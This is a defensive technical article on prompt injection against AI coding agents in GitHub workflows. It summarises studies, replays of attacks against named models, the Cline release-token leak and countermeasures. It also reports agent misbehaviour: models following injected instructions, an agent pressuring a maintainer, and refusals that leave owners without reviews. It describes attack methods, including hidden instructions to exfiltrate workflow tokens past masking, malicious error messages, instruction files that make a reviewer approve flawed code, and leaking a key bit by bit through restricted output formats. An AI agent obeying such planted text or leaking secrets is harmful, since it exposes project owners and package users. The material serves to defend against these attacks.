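The attacks were rare but often carefully targeted. Nineteen were against projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, which means the attacker had read the project's workflow first. In July 2026, for example, someone filed a plausible bug report in the repository of Google's Gemini coding agent. It contained hidden instructions for the agent that looks for duplicate reports to copy the workflow token to a place where later steps might publish it, in a form that GitHub's automatic secret masking would miss.

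Another attack needed no technical knowledge. The owner of a small game bot let a coding agent carry out feature requests from the bot's users. One user asked for a new command that would also secretly award them a million points, and told the agent not to mention the points during review.

Most hidden text for AI systems was harmless. Of 2,281 confirmed examples, two thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents. Others were requests for visiting agents to identify themselves or instructions to a reviewer about which language to use. This makes it hard to detect attacks automatically. One of the study's AI models labelled 1,019 of the reviewed items as attacks, but only 32 were.

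The count of 43 attempts is a minimum, because the study left out attacks written in visible text and covered only a small sample of comments. The study did not establish whether any of the attempts succeeded against a live project. The average of one in 3.3 million is a poor guide to the risk for any particular repository, since attackers choose their targets. A well-known project with a public AI workflow is likely to attract more attempts than an obscure one.

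Attack text also tends to stay online. When Nakibly and Babo checked on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online in full. Maintainers had closed some of the issues that contained them, but closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent that searches old issues can still read the attack.

### How current models respond

Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks against five recent models. Each model played the targeted agent and responded once to each attack. The researchers recorded the actions it requested but did not carry them out.

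GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, followed 8 of the 43 attacks (19%). These were four of the eight attempts to dictate a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 followed none. Seven of Luna's eight failures occurred in a job that runs on every new issue, for which owners who want to save money are likely to choose a small model.

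A refusal protects the secrets but leaves the owner without a review. Opus 5.5 returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, compared with 6 when the researchers removed the hidden text. If a project treats a missing review as a pass, an attacker could try to provoke a refusal to get a harmful change through.

In *CARI*, a second recent study with much less comforting results, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) put malicious instructions in error messages. Programmers often connect their code to a service that someone else runs, and when a request fails, the service returns a message explaining the problem. A coding agent reads the message and tries to fix the fault. An attacker who controls the service can present a harmful action as the repair.

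A simple research agent carried out the harmful action in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%) across ten attacks, five models and four programming languages. The attacks also succeeded 61.3% of the time against OpenAI's Codex and 58.7% against Anthropic's Claude Code, two finished products with their own protections.

The researchers then placed identical text in three different places to see how much the location mattered.

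| Where the agent met the same text | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In a debugging file | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| In a log from the running program | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| In an error message after the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

GitInject also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted every attack in ordinary pull request text. The two studies used different agents and attacks, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But the 2.2% and 97.8% come from the same agent and the same text, so a model can look safe or almost defenceless depending on where the tester puts the attack.

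Fu and colleagues studied teams whose members run separate services, not strangers on GitHub, but the example repository could have the same weakness if its agent runs the tests in a pull request. The stranger writes those tests and can choose what they print when they fail.

Instructions that gave the agents general advice to be careful had little effect. Instructions that explicitly banned particular actions stopped many attacks, but also made the agents refuse a considerable amount of legitimate work.

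### Why a low success rate is not a bound

An attack that fails in all five tests may still have a true success rate as high as 43.4%, as an earlier section calculated. More tests can lower that figure, but they help only if they resemble what an attacker will do next. In Nakibly and Babo's replay, four of the models followed none of 43 different attacks. The same formula would put the upper limit for each of these models at 8.2%, but only if the attacks were a random sample of everything attackers might try. They were not, because people wrote them for particular projects, mostly before the tested models were in use there, and had no chance to revise them after a failure.

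Real attackers revise their attacks. One person in the study sent the same request to a project twice, disguising its characters the second time, apparently to get past a filter. Fu and colleagues found that Codex and Claude Code blocked several attacks that contained explicit commands. When the researchers rewrote those attacks as ordinary-sounding diagnostic advice, several worked again. The first success rate therefore applies only to the original wording, which an attacker can change.

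An attacker can also move the text to a different place. An owner might test a thousand pull request descriptions, find that no attack succeeds, and learn nothing about instruction files or error messages. New versions of agent programs add more places to try. During the study by Isbarov and colleagues, the kinds of project files that agents load expanded from plain text instructions to include custom commands and tools, which the study did not test.

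Success rates can also change even if the attacker and the owner do nothing. A provider might fix a weakness, as the companies that received these reports may since have done, or replace the model behind an agent with one that behaves differently. A bound calculated on the assumption that the agent is hostile does not depend on these rates.

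## What is the most an injected agent can do?

The most an injected agent can do depends on what its job can read, what it can change and where it can send text. The wording of the injection doesn't matter, because the method assumes the agent does whatever the attacker wants. The same sentence in a pull request might waste a few dollars in one project, but in another let a stranger publish software under that project's name.

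### Five setups

The table gives the largest possible loss for each of five setups. Each setup gives the agent all the powers of the one above it. The dollar figures come from the example repository, with $30 of headroom left. They apply if programs outside the agent limit the project to 10 reviews a day and each review to 50 cents.

| What the agent can do | Money | Secrets | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
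| Post comments, with no secret in reach | $5 a day, $40 this month | None | No direct change |
| Read the model key | $195 in the month of the leak, $215 in each later month | The key and any stored data it opens | No direct change |
| Run commands with network access | The same, plus the bill for any other key on the runner | Everything the job can read | No direct change, unless other jobs use files that this one can alter |
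| Write to the repository | The same, plus whatever later jobs can spend | The secrets of every job that runs the altered code | The whole project |
| Publish a package | The same for the owner; no fixed limit for users | Secrets on the machines that install the package | Every machine that installs a harmful version |

An agent that can only comment still costs money each time it runs. The spend cap stops the reviews after $30, or after $40 at most if the provider's 10-minute delay spans midnight and allows two days' worth of reviews. This loss occurs even if the model resists the attacker. Isbarov and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 with a pull request description that used all 65,536 characters GitHub allows. A review cost $1.11 when the agent complied and 32 cents when it refused. Without a limit on the number of reviews, 94 refusals would use up the $30.

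The researchers also describe an attack that they chose not to test. A stranger repeatedly submits material that the model provider forbids until the provider restricts or suspends the owner's key. A spend cap does not prevent this. They rate the severity as low because maintainers can see every such pull request and an owner can limit the damage by giving each repository its own key.

If the agent can read the model key, the limits on reviews no longer help. The attacker can have the agent post the key in a comment, then spend the $195 directly.

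An agent with a shell can run any command, which extends the list to everything in the job. On a default GitHub runner, that includes saved tokens and the settings of other running programs. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* tells owners who use their own machines as runners to keep those machines away from internal systems and not to reuse them between jobs. If an owner ignores this advice, the bound also has to cover whatever the machine can reach on the company's network.

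With write access, an attacker can plant code that will run later in test, build and release jobs, which have their own secrets. Requiring a person to approve every change to the main branch limits this, provided the agent cannot give the approval itself. The rule should also protect release tags, because anyone who downloads a project by its tag receives whatever code the tag points to.

The right to publish a package moves most of the harm to other people's machines, where the owner has no way to limit it.

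### GitHub's rules for tokens and triggers

An owner can set the workflow token's permissions for a whole workflow or for one job. Once the owner lists any permissions, GitHub sets all the others to none. GitHub's *Assigning permissions to jobs* explains that all steps and commands in a job that use the token have the same permissions. An agent therefore gets any permission the owner grants for another step in its job, and an owner who wants the agent to have less access must run it in a separate job.

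If a workflow lists no permissions, the project's default applies. In February 2023, GitHub made the default read-only for new organisations, except those that inherit a setting from a parent enterprise account (GitHub, 2023). It left existing projects unchanged, so an older project may still give write access to every job that doesn't set narrower permissions.

For pull requests from forks, the choice of trigger matters even more.

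| | `pull_request` | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow file that runs | The version in the pull request | The version on the project's default branch |
| Code that the standard step copies | The pull request's | The project's own |
| Workflow token | Read-only | Can have write access |
| Other secrets | Withheld | Available |

A stranger who opens a pull request can rewrite a workflow triggered by `pull_request`, so GitHub gives that job very little access. A workflow triggered by `pull_request_target` runs only the project's own code by default, so GitHub can safely give it secrets.

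The danger comes when an owner changes the copying step to fetch the stranger's code and a later step runs it. GitHub calls this a "pwn request" and says it has caused several attacks on software that other projects depend on. Owners can make the same mistake in workflows triggered by a comment or by another workflow finishing.

GitHub advises treating the fetched code as data and never running it. That is hard to apply to an agent, because an agent acts on the text it reads. An instruction file in the fetched code can take control of the agent even if no program from the pull request runs.

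In June 2026, GitHub released a version of the copying step that won't fetch unreviewed code from a fork into a workflow with secrets, and scheduled the same change to older versions for July (GitHub, 2026). An owner can switch the protection off, and it doesn't cover code that a workflow fetches in other ways.

In a larger change, GitHub will block the `pull_request_target` trigger in all public repositories unless a policy explicitly allows it, according to *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026). The block takes effect on 2 December, a month later than first planned. The rule at first only recorded the runs it would have stopped. GitHub also scheduled brownouts, temporary periods of enforcement, before the permanent block.

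To keep its reviewer after that date, the example repository needs a policy that allows the trigger, and probably a second exemption that lets the agent read the stranger's code. Owners are now less likely to create such a setup by accident, but the bound is the same for those who opt out. Neither change protects an agent that reads issues, which carried a stranger's text in most of the exploitable workflows that Wang and colleagues found.

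Some owners keep secrets in an environment, a named group of settings with rules about which branches may use it. According to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), GitHub checks a `pull_request_target` run against the default branch. The run therefore passes a rule that admits only that branch, even if a stranger's pull request started it.

Owners can also limit who starts the agent. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) announced rules that specify which users and events may start workflows. Few AI tools have their own check on who starts them. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 reusable workflow steps that their publishers or search results presented as AI-assisted, and only 21 let the owner control who could start them. The total overstates the number of AI tools, since 301 of the steps turned out not to use a language model.

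GitHub can also hold each outside contribution until a maintainer approves the run. Isbarov and colleagues point out that this blocks every attack until approval, because the agent doesn't start. Once approved, the agent has the same authority it would have had without the hold, so a maintainer who approves without reading the pull request gets no protection.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advises against combining private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out in the same agent. If an owner completely removes any one of the three, a stranger cannot use the agent to steal secrets. Willison prefers this to products that try to detect attacks, because a product that catches 95% of attacks still lets some through and attackers can keep trying.

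A single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which connects AI assistants to GitHub. It could read public issues that an attacker had written, access the user's private repositories and create pull requests that exposed the private data.

An agent that reviews outside contributions has to read untrusted text, so the owner cannot remove that exposure. The outward channel is almost as hard to remove. Willison calls the possible channels "almost limitless", because any web request, image address or link can carry stolen text. Blocking the runner's network access closes most of them, but the agent can still put stolen text in the comment it posts.

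An injected agent can leak a secret by posting it in a public comment, where the attacker can read it. The agent can also disguise the secret so that neither a maintainer nor an automatic scanner recognises it.

A hostile agent could leak an entire key in one run through a free-form comment. Restricting the comment's format slows the leak but doesn't stop it. If a separate program reduces each review to "pass" or "fail", the agent could still reveal one bit of a secret per run. A key of 100 random letters and digits contains roughly 600 bits, so at 10 reviews a day the theft would take about 60 days. Replacing the key every 27 days would keep more than half of those bits secret.

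This leaves private data as the part to remove. The code in a public repository is already public, so the agent has nothing private to reveal if the owner keeps every key and token away from it. In a private repository the code itself is private, so the owner has to check who can read the comments.

The trifecta covers only the theft of information, so removing one part of it does not protect the budget or the code.

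### How Cline's release token leaked

A job can still have a route to more authority after its owner has correctly restricted its token. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account, and *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan) gives the analysis by Adnan Khan, the researcher who had found the underlying flaw.

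In December 2025, Cline added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and Claude could run commands. The job's token let Claude read the code and write to issues, but not change the code. The only secret Claude could access directly was the model key. Willison (2026) notes that the job had no release secrets, which limited what an injection could do directly.

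The issue-sorting job shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test releases. A cache stores files between runs so that jobs don't have to download them again. At the time, any workflow on the default branch could write to it, even one that didn't use caching. An attacker who controlled the issue sorter could push out the saved files and put altered ones in their place. The nightly workflow would then load and run the altered files with access to its publishing credentials.

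Those credentials could also publish Cline's regular releases. The two marketplaces for its editor extension tied each token to the publisher rather than to a single product, and on npm the nightly and regular versions belonged to the same package. A stranger who opened an issue could therefore reach the regular releases in three steps, even though each job's own settings looked restricted.

Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran the injected command every time. He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and followed up three times, but Cline fixed it only after he published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline had removed the workflows and started replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The management page it checked showed no active tokens.

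The next day, an anonymous sender told Khan that the stolen credentials still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all. On 17 February, someone used the one token that still worked to publish a version that also installed openclaw, an unrelated and legitimate open-source program. Apart from that and the version number, the package matched the previous release. Cline published a replacement about eight hours later. A package with 10,000 installations a day reaches about 3,300 machines in that time, so a harmful version could have done serious damage.

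Nobody has shown how the token was stolen. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, but he could not confirm that the attacker got in through the issue sorter. The sorter was the most obvious route, and his research shows that an attacker could have used it.

Cline says that its source code was never compromised, because the issue sorter had no permission to change it. That limit held, but it did not protect people who installed the package. When owners list an agent's authority, they should include every place where the agent can leave something for a more powerful job to use. These places include caches, saved build files, and the disk of a runner that several jobs share.

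Cline has since removed its AI issue sorter and stopped using caches in release workflows. It now publishes to npm without long-lived tokens, and it tests an old credential directly before treating it as revoked. GitHub now gives workflows triggered by `pull_request_target` read-only access to the default branch's cache, unless the owner opts out. GitHub's description of that limit doesn't mention workflows triggered by issues, as Cline's was, so owners of similar workflows should test whether theirs can write to the cache.

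### Countermeasures and what they remove

Isbarov and colleagues also tried filters and combinations of countermeasures against the same nine attacks, and counted how many of five legitimate review tasks the agent still completed.

| Countermeasure | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Legitimate tasks completed, of 5 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | |
| Do not store the workflow token on disk | 6 | 5 | Removes authority |
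| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 | Removes authority |
| Delete Markdown files from the copied pull request | 3 | 4 | Filters input |
| All three together, the low-cost set | 2 | 4 | Both |
| Accept only trusted authors | 0 | 4 | Filters input |
| Low-cost set plus trusted authors only | 0 | 3 | Both |

Keeping the token off the disk lowers the bound because a hostile agent can't then read it from a file. Doing so had no downside in these tests, and the researchers recommend it for every repository, with or without an AI agent.

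Restricting tools lowers the bound only if none of the remaining tools can reach the secret. The restriction blocked the commands the researchers used to recover Google's model key, but the researchers warn that there may be other ways to reach it. A tool that only reads files could provide one, depending on which files it can open.

Deleting Markdown files removes the instruction files used in the tests, but also legitimate documentation, which explains the lost task. This limit is fragile because each agent's maker decides which files the agent treats as instructions, and the newer custom commands and tools are not Markdown files.

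Two attacks still worked against the low-cost set of defenses. In one, an attacker used the pull request's description to persuade the agent to approve flawed code. The other was denial of wallet, in which an attacker runs up the victim's usage bill.

Having the agent review only trusted authors' pull requests stopped all nine attacks, but that result was guaranteed because all nine came from outsiders' pull requests. GitHub can enforce this filter whatever the model does, so it reliably limits who can start the agent. It does not limit what the agent can do once started. A trusted author may copy in a stranger's text without noticing an injection, and a harmful instruction file merged earlier will still load.

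The full combination is the safer choice for a repository with valuable secrets, because the other measures still limit the damage if hostile text gets past the author filter through a trusted author. On these numbers, the author filter alone looks better, since it stops as many attacks and preserves one more task.

The small number of tests makes any finer ranking unreliable. One task more or less changes the completion rate by 20 percentage points. By the formula used earlier, zero successes in nine attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 30%, even if the attacks were a random sample. The researchers instead chose attacks that already worked, and left out the two that came through issues. An attacker who knows a project's countermeasures will also look for something they don't cover.

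### Keeping the model key out of the agent's reach

Moving the model key out of the agent's reach would cut the example repository's bound for the month from $195 to $40. Hiding the key from the agent's commands, as Google's agent program does, is not enough if those commands run on the same machine with the same access rights as the program that holds the key.

A stronger arrangement puts the key in a separate forwarding program, as GitHub does in its own agent system.

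1. The workflow starts the forwarding program in its own container, or on another machine, and gives the key only to that program.
2. The agent starts in a container that has no key and no network connection except to the forwarding program.
3. The agent sends its requests without a key. The forwarding program adds the key and passes them to the provider.
4. The forwarding program accepts only ordinary requests to one chosen model. It stops serving the agent when the review has cost 50 cents.
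5. When the job ends, the workflow shuts down both containers.

This separation fails if the agent can choose where the program forwards requests, because it can then have the key sent to an attacker's server. It also fails if the agent can control the container software, which lets it look inside the other container. Error messages and logs must not contain the key. The program should also refuse requests for stored files and batch jobs, since a review needs neither and both create losses that the 50-cent limit may not catch.

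A hostile agent can still spend the 50 cents, but the attacker cannot take the key and use it after the job ends. An owner who cannot set this up should assume the attacker will get the key and plan for a loss of $195.

The workflow token needs similar treatment. In GitHub's agent system, the agent is read-only, and each run has one added job that posts the agent's comment for it. That job must handle the agent's text only as text, because a script that acts on the text would give the agent back some of its authority.

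### Testing a bound with a hostile script

Owners can test a claimed bound by replacing the agent with a script that tries to exceed it. This is a better test than a prompt injection because a model may refuse the injected instruction, and owners then don't learn what the job would have allowed.

1. Create a disposable repository, copy in all the project's workflows, and replace every secret with a unique fake.
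2. Replace the agent with the script, leaving the job, permissions and container unchanged.
3. Open a pull request or issue from a second account that has no rights in the repository.
4. Let the script search for the fake secrets, try to change code, labels and the cache, contact a server that the owner controls, and exceed the spending limit.
5. Check the repository, the server's records and the bill, without relying on the script's own report.
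6. Delete the repository.

The second account matters because GitHub treats outsiders differently. The attack on the test-repair workflow, for example, worked only from the owner's account. The fake secrets can reveal when an attack on one job exposes secrets in another. In a copy of Cline's repository, testing the issue sorter alone would have turned up no publishing token, but including the nightly workflow could have shown the fake token leaking through the altered cache.

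Checking the spending limit requires a real model key, which should have a very low cap and no other use.

A disposable repository can be safer than the real one, which would make the result misleading. If the owner creates it in a new organisation, its workflow token will probably be read-only by default, while the real project's token may still have the older write access. But if the owner creates it in the real organisation, the script might reach that organisation's secrets. A new organisation is the better choice, as long as the owner copies the real project's permissions and trigger policies into it.

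If the script does something the bound rules out, the bound is wrong. The bound could still be wrong even if every attempt fails, because the test covers only those attempts. Isbarov and colleagues report that a live run with a new repository usually takes one to two minutes, so an owner can repeat the test whenever a workflow or an agent program changes.

The test's isolation may also be faulty. Before running a hostile script, the owner should use harmless requests to check that the test environment cannot reach real systems. The script should only read fake secrets and leave harmless marks, so that it does no damage if the isolation fails.

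## What can a wrong automated comment cause, and what can it not?

Posting a comment on a pull request does not by itself change the code, merge a branch or run a program. But the comment can do worse than waste its readers' time if a person believes it, if a program acts on it, or if making its content public does damage.

The harm a wrong comment can cause depends on what the people and programs that read it can do, whether the model made a mistake or a stranger dictated the comment. If a maintainer fully believes the comment, he can merge any change his account allows.

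### Three ways for a review to be wrong

Each kind of error needs comparing with what would have happened if the project had no automated reviewer.

| Error | Without an automated review | What the error adds |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm: the comment reports a problem that doesn't exist | Nobody raises the problem | Time spent checking, and perhaps a good change delayed or abandoned |
| Missed defect: the comment passes over a real problem | A person has to find the problem unaided | Nothing, unless the person now checks less carefully |
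| Harmful fix: the comment suggests code that contains a defect | The defect doesn't exist | A new defect, if somebody applies the suggestion |

A false alarm is usually the least harmful error, but the time spent checking comments adds up. If the example repository's agent reviews 10 pull requests a day and each of three maintainers spends five minutes checking its comments on each one, the checking takes two and a half hours of maintainer time a day.

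Even useful suggestions take time to check. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024. When a reviewer commented on a colleague's code, an AI system generated a patch. Reviewers felt responsible for checking the patch as well as the code, so reviews took longer, and Meta withdrew the feature. The slowdown disappeared once Meta showed the patches only to the code's author and collapsed them for reviewers.

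### When a missed defect is worse than no review

An AI reviewer can help on average and still make an attack easier. Suppose a maintainer working alone finds 60 out of 100 security flaws. An AI reviewer then flags 50 of the 100, and the maintainer confirms all 50. The clean reviews of the other 50 make him less careful, so he finds only 40% of those, or 20. Together they catch 70 flaws instead of 60.

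An attacker, however, will try to submit only flaws that the AI misses. Of 100 such flaws, the maintainer would have found 60 without the AI but finds only 40 with it, so 20 more get through even though the AI improved the average.

In general, let *p* be the share of flaws that the maintainer finds alone, *a* the share that the AI flags, and *q* the share that the maintainer finds among those the AI missed. If he confirms every flaw that the AI flags, the reviewer helps when

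*a* + (1 − *a*) × *q* > *p*.

If an attacker can always get past the AI, *a* is zero, and the reviewer does harm whenever *q* is less than *p*. The example assumes that the flaws the AI misses are no harder for a person to find than the others.

The important quantity is therefore how much less a person finds after a reassuring review. The most direct evidence comes from *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), a controlled experiment with 29 professional developers. Developers who started from an AI-generated review concentrated on the places it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere. Even an accurate review can apparently lower *q* by drawing attention to the wrong lines.

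### Do developers follow AI reviews?

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) collected a larger set of decisions for *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*. They asked 34 people with programming experience, including professional developers and students, to each accept or reject nine real changes to Python code. GPT-4o, an older model, had reviewed every change. For three changes, participants saw only its recommendation. For another three, they also saw its reasons, and for the remaining three, they saw the recommendation, the reasons and detailed notes on the code.

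Agreement with the AI was highest, at 89.22% (91 of 102 decisions), when it gave reasons without the detailed notes. The detailed notes produced the highest trust score, 3.99 out of 5, but less agreement. The researchers suggest that fuller explanations may lead people to question recommendations more often. Recommendations without reasons scored lowest on both trust and agreement.

These figures do not measure over-reliance, because a developer should agree with a correct recommendation. A test of over-reliance has to count how often people follow wrong ones. The changes were also short (fewer than 55 lines), and a fault in the random assignment paired some sets of changes with some types of review more often than others. Participants who saw only a recommendation often followed it but never gave agreement with the AI as a reason for their decision. This suggests that asking reviewers about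 the AI's influence would be unreliable.

Reviewers may also become less careful over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

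Yu and colleagues consider habit a better explanation than well-founded trust, partly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the researchers did not measure code quality directly, and if the agents improved, approving more of their work with fewer comments would be reasonable. The study also concerns AI-written code, so it is only indirect evidence about AI-written comments.

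None of this research gives a value of *q* that an owner could use in a worst-case bound. For a strict bound, the owner has to assume that a reassuring comment can make a maintainer miss the flaw.

### Reviews that an attacker controls

A stranger can deliberately produce a reassuring comment. In one attack that Isbarov and colleagues tested, a pull request added code to protect a website against forged requests. The code compared a secret value with the value a visitor sent, but used an ordinary comparison, which can stop at the first character that differs. An attacker may be able to work out the secret piece by piece by measuring tiny differences in response time. A note in the code falsely claimed that the comparison always took the same time.

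The pull request also contained a file that the agent loaded as the owner's guidance. It contained an instruction for the reviewer to ignore such comparisons because a separate security team would check them. Claude then commented that the code handled the comparison appropriately, and raised only points unrelated to security. In a paired run without the file, Claude flagged the flaw.

The attacker gained more from this comment than from no comment, because the agent called the flawed line correct. A maintainer who was unsure about the comparison might have looked it up if nobody had commented, but could easily trust the agent instead.

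Isbarov and colleagues counted four successful attacks of this kind. Three used instruction files, one each for the agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The fourth put a fake audit notice in the pull request's description. It worked on GPT-4o mini and two of the three Gemini models, but on none of the Claude models.

All four still worked when the researchers restricted the agent's tools or stopped it from merging code, because the attack succeeds if the agent fails to give a warning.

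The tests show that an attacker can choose when the reviewer errs, but they ended with the review, so they do not show how many maintainers would have merged the code. An owner could copy the tests' paired design by reviewing a suspicious change twice, once with its instruction files and once without. That doubles the amount of reviewing and would miss an attack that works through the description.

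### Harmful fixes and pressure

A suggested fix can introduce a flaw into sound code. In the attack on the test-repair workflow described earlier, Claude edited the code directly, adding the method that a test required but writing it with the same unsafe comparison. If an agent suggested that method in a comment instead, the code would not change until a person applied the suggestion. A busy author might apply it without checking, though, because it looks like the answer to a reviewer's complaint.

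Owners should treat a suggested fix as code from a stranger. The dangerous case is a fix added after a maintainer has approved the pull request, because the approval then covers code the maintainer never saw. Requiring a new approval after every change prevents this.

Comments can also contain requests for a maintainer to do something outside the code, such as open a link, change a setting or run a command. These requests may look more credible because they come from the project's own reviewer.

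In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that an agent had pressured a maintainer, who rejected the code. An agent can apply this kind of pressure without permission to change a repository, as long as it can post text somewhere. The maintainer's refusal was enough in that case, but it doesn't bound the worst case, because someone else might have given in.

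### When a program acts on the answer

People can doubt a comment, but a program that takes the agent's answer as input will normally process it as programmed. In this pattern, which Wang and colleagues call "prompt-to-script", a stranger's text enters a model's prompt and influences its answer, and a later script uses that answer to change something.

It accounted for 419 of the 496 confirmed exploitable workflows (84.5%). In 103 workflows, the stranger's text reached an agent that could itself use tools, and 26 workflows had both problems.

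The step that posts a comment can itself be dangerous, as one prompt-to-script case shows. GitHub publishes template workflows for projects to copy, including one that has a model summarise each new issue and then posts the summary as a comment. The model had no tools, but the template inserted the summary directly into a shell command, so certain punctuation in the summary could make the shell treat the rest of it as further commands. The step also held a workflow token that could write to issues. A stranger who influenced the summary could therefore run commands on the runner with that token.

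GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026 by storing the summary in a variable, which the shell treats as data. Existing copies don't update automatically, and Wang and colleagues found 93 workflows that still used the old version.

Checking the form of an answer is not always enough. An example workflow from Google used Gemini to choose labels for a batch of issues and return each issue's number with its labels. The script that applied the labels checked that they were valid, but not that the issue belonged to the batch. One malicious issue could cause the script to relabel an unrelated issue or pull request. Google fixed the example after the researchers reported it, but more than 100 other workflows had used it or a close variant.

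A safe script has to check both the action in the model's answer and where it would apply. In Google's example, the script should accept only labels from a fixed list and only issue numbers that it sent to the model. Even then, the model could put a permitted label on the wrong issue in the batch, so the owner should work out the worst that any permitted answer could cause.

Wang and colleagues also advise giving an agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the stranger's text out of the owner's instructions, but the agent still reads that text, so its answer still needs to be checked.

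Existing scanners may not find these problems. The researchers ran four other tools on the same workflows, and none detected any prompt-to-script cases. The comparison favours the researchers' own program, because they counted only cases it had found and did not set up the other tools to follow a model's output into later steps. But a workflow owner who gets a clean result from one of those tools still has to read the scripts.

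### Can a comment start another workflow?

Some workflows start when a comment appears. A maintainer might post a short command to rerun the tests or merge a pull request, and a program checks who wrote the command and then carries it out. If the review agent could start such a program, it could use the program's permissions by posting a comment.

A wrong review comment posted with GitHub's workflow token cannot directly start a workflow that listens for comments. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, most events that a job causes with this token do not start another workflow. GitHub made this rule to prevent workflows from triggering one another endlessly.

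The rule does not apply to a personal access token, which acts for a user, or to a token issued to a GitHub App, a program registered with the platform. Owners sometimes choose one of these tokens because they want one workflow to start the next.

| What the agent's job does | With the workflow token | With an app or personal token |
|---|---|---|
| Posts a comment or adds a label | Starts no workflow | Starts any workflow that listens for it |
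| Opens or updates a pull request | The new workflow run waits for approval from someone with write access | The workflow can start without that approval |
| Sends an event meant for starting workflows | Starts the workflow | Starts the workflow |

Changing the token can raise the worst-case bound even if the comment stays the same. For example, an owner might replace the workflow token so that a label triggers some tests, without realizing that the automated reviewer's comments can now trigger a release.

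GitHub's rule also applies only when the comment appears. A workflow scheduled to run every night can still read the day's comments and act on them. Programs outside GitHub's workflow system, such as another company's merge bot, may monitor a repository's comments in their own way, so the owner has to check each program separately.

A merge bot merges a pull request when certain conditions hold, such as passing tests and a particular label. If one condition depends on the AI reviewer's verdict, the reviewer can influence whether code is merged even though its token can't change a file. Checking who wrote a merge command may not help, because a bot that rejects the command from a stranger may accept it from the project's own review account. This is another confused deputy, since the stranger uses the reviewer's authority.

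Other agents may also react to comments. GitHub says that users can ask Copilot to make changes by mentioning it in a pull request comment, and that it normally adds those changes directly to the pull request's branch. Before connecting two agents, an owner should test whether either responds to the other's comments. If one does, everything the other writes is untrusted input to it, and the worst-case bound has to include what the responding agent is authorized to do.

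### Can a bot's approval count?

Many projects require at least one approval before anyone can merge a pull request. A comment such as "this looks ready" does not meet that requirement. By default, GitHub's Copilot reviewer leaves a comment review, which does not count as an approval.

Administrators can now let Copilot approve pull requests. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), published on 1 September, announced the option, which is in public preview and off by default. When it is on, Copilot's approval satisfies the rule in the same way as a teammate's, according to GitHub.

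Every Copilot review now also includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. No setting makes the assessment alone count towards the merge rule, but it could still influence a maintainer, who sees a short verdict before reading the code.

With approvals turned on, a manipulated review could supply the one approval that a project requires. Isbarov and colleagues did not test Copilot's reviewer, so their results don't show that their attacks would work on it, but a worst-case bound must assume that some attack would. If the project requires only one approval and has no other check, the bound includes merging any change that Copilot is allowed to approve.

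Repository administrators can restrict Copilot's approvals to certain files, which lowers the bound. Allowing it to approve only documentation might be reasonable, but not if the documentation folder also contains instruction files that other agents follow. Requiring a second approval from a person is safer. GitHub also cancels Copilot's approval when new commits arrive, so an attacker cannot get approval for a harmless change and then add a harmful one.

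A similar rule applies when Copilot writes the code. GitHub does not count an approval from the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request, so someone else has to review the change. An owner who also lets Copilot approve pull requests should test whether Copilot's approval could replace that second person's review.

### Harm from publication alone

A comment can do damage even if every maintainer ignores it and no program reads it. The clearest case is a comment that contains an API key, which a thief can use as soon as it is public. In the example repository, such a comment could cost up to $195 in the month of the leak, which is the bound for the key itself.

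Deleting the comment does not undo the leak. GitHub often emails comments to people who follow the conversation, and those copies stay in their inboxes. Others may have saved the page. The owner can revoke a leaked key, but if the agent publishes a customer's address or part of a private file, the owner can only limit further copying.

An agent might also accuse a contributor of planting malicious code when the contributor made an honest mistake or no mistake at all. The comment appears under the project's name, and people who received it by email may never see a correction. An attacker could dictate an accusation against somebody else, which would carry more weight coming from the project's reviewer. Spend caps and restrictions on code changes don't limit this harm, which is hard to express in dollars.

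A fixed format protects much better than an instruction to be polite. A separate program could accept only a line number and a category from a short list, such as "possible error" or "missing test", and write the public comment itself. The agent could still be wrong, but it could not name a person or make up an accusation.

As with a pass-or-fail verdict, the comment's format only slows the leak of a secret that the agent can access. If a comment can list 10 findings, each with a line number between 1 and 1,000, each number can carry about 10 bits and the whole comment about 100. A hostile agent could then publish the 600 bits of a model key in six reviews, which takes less than a day at 10 reviews a day.

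### When a wrong comment costs only time

A wrong comment can cost no more than its readers' time if all of the following conditions hold.

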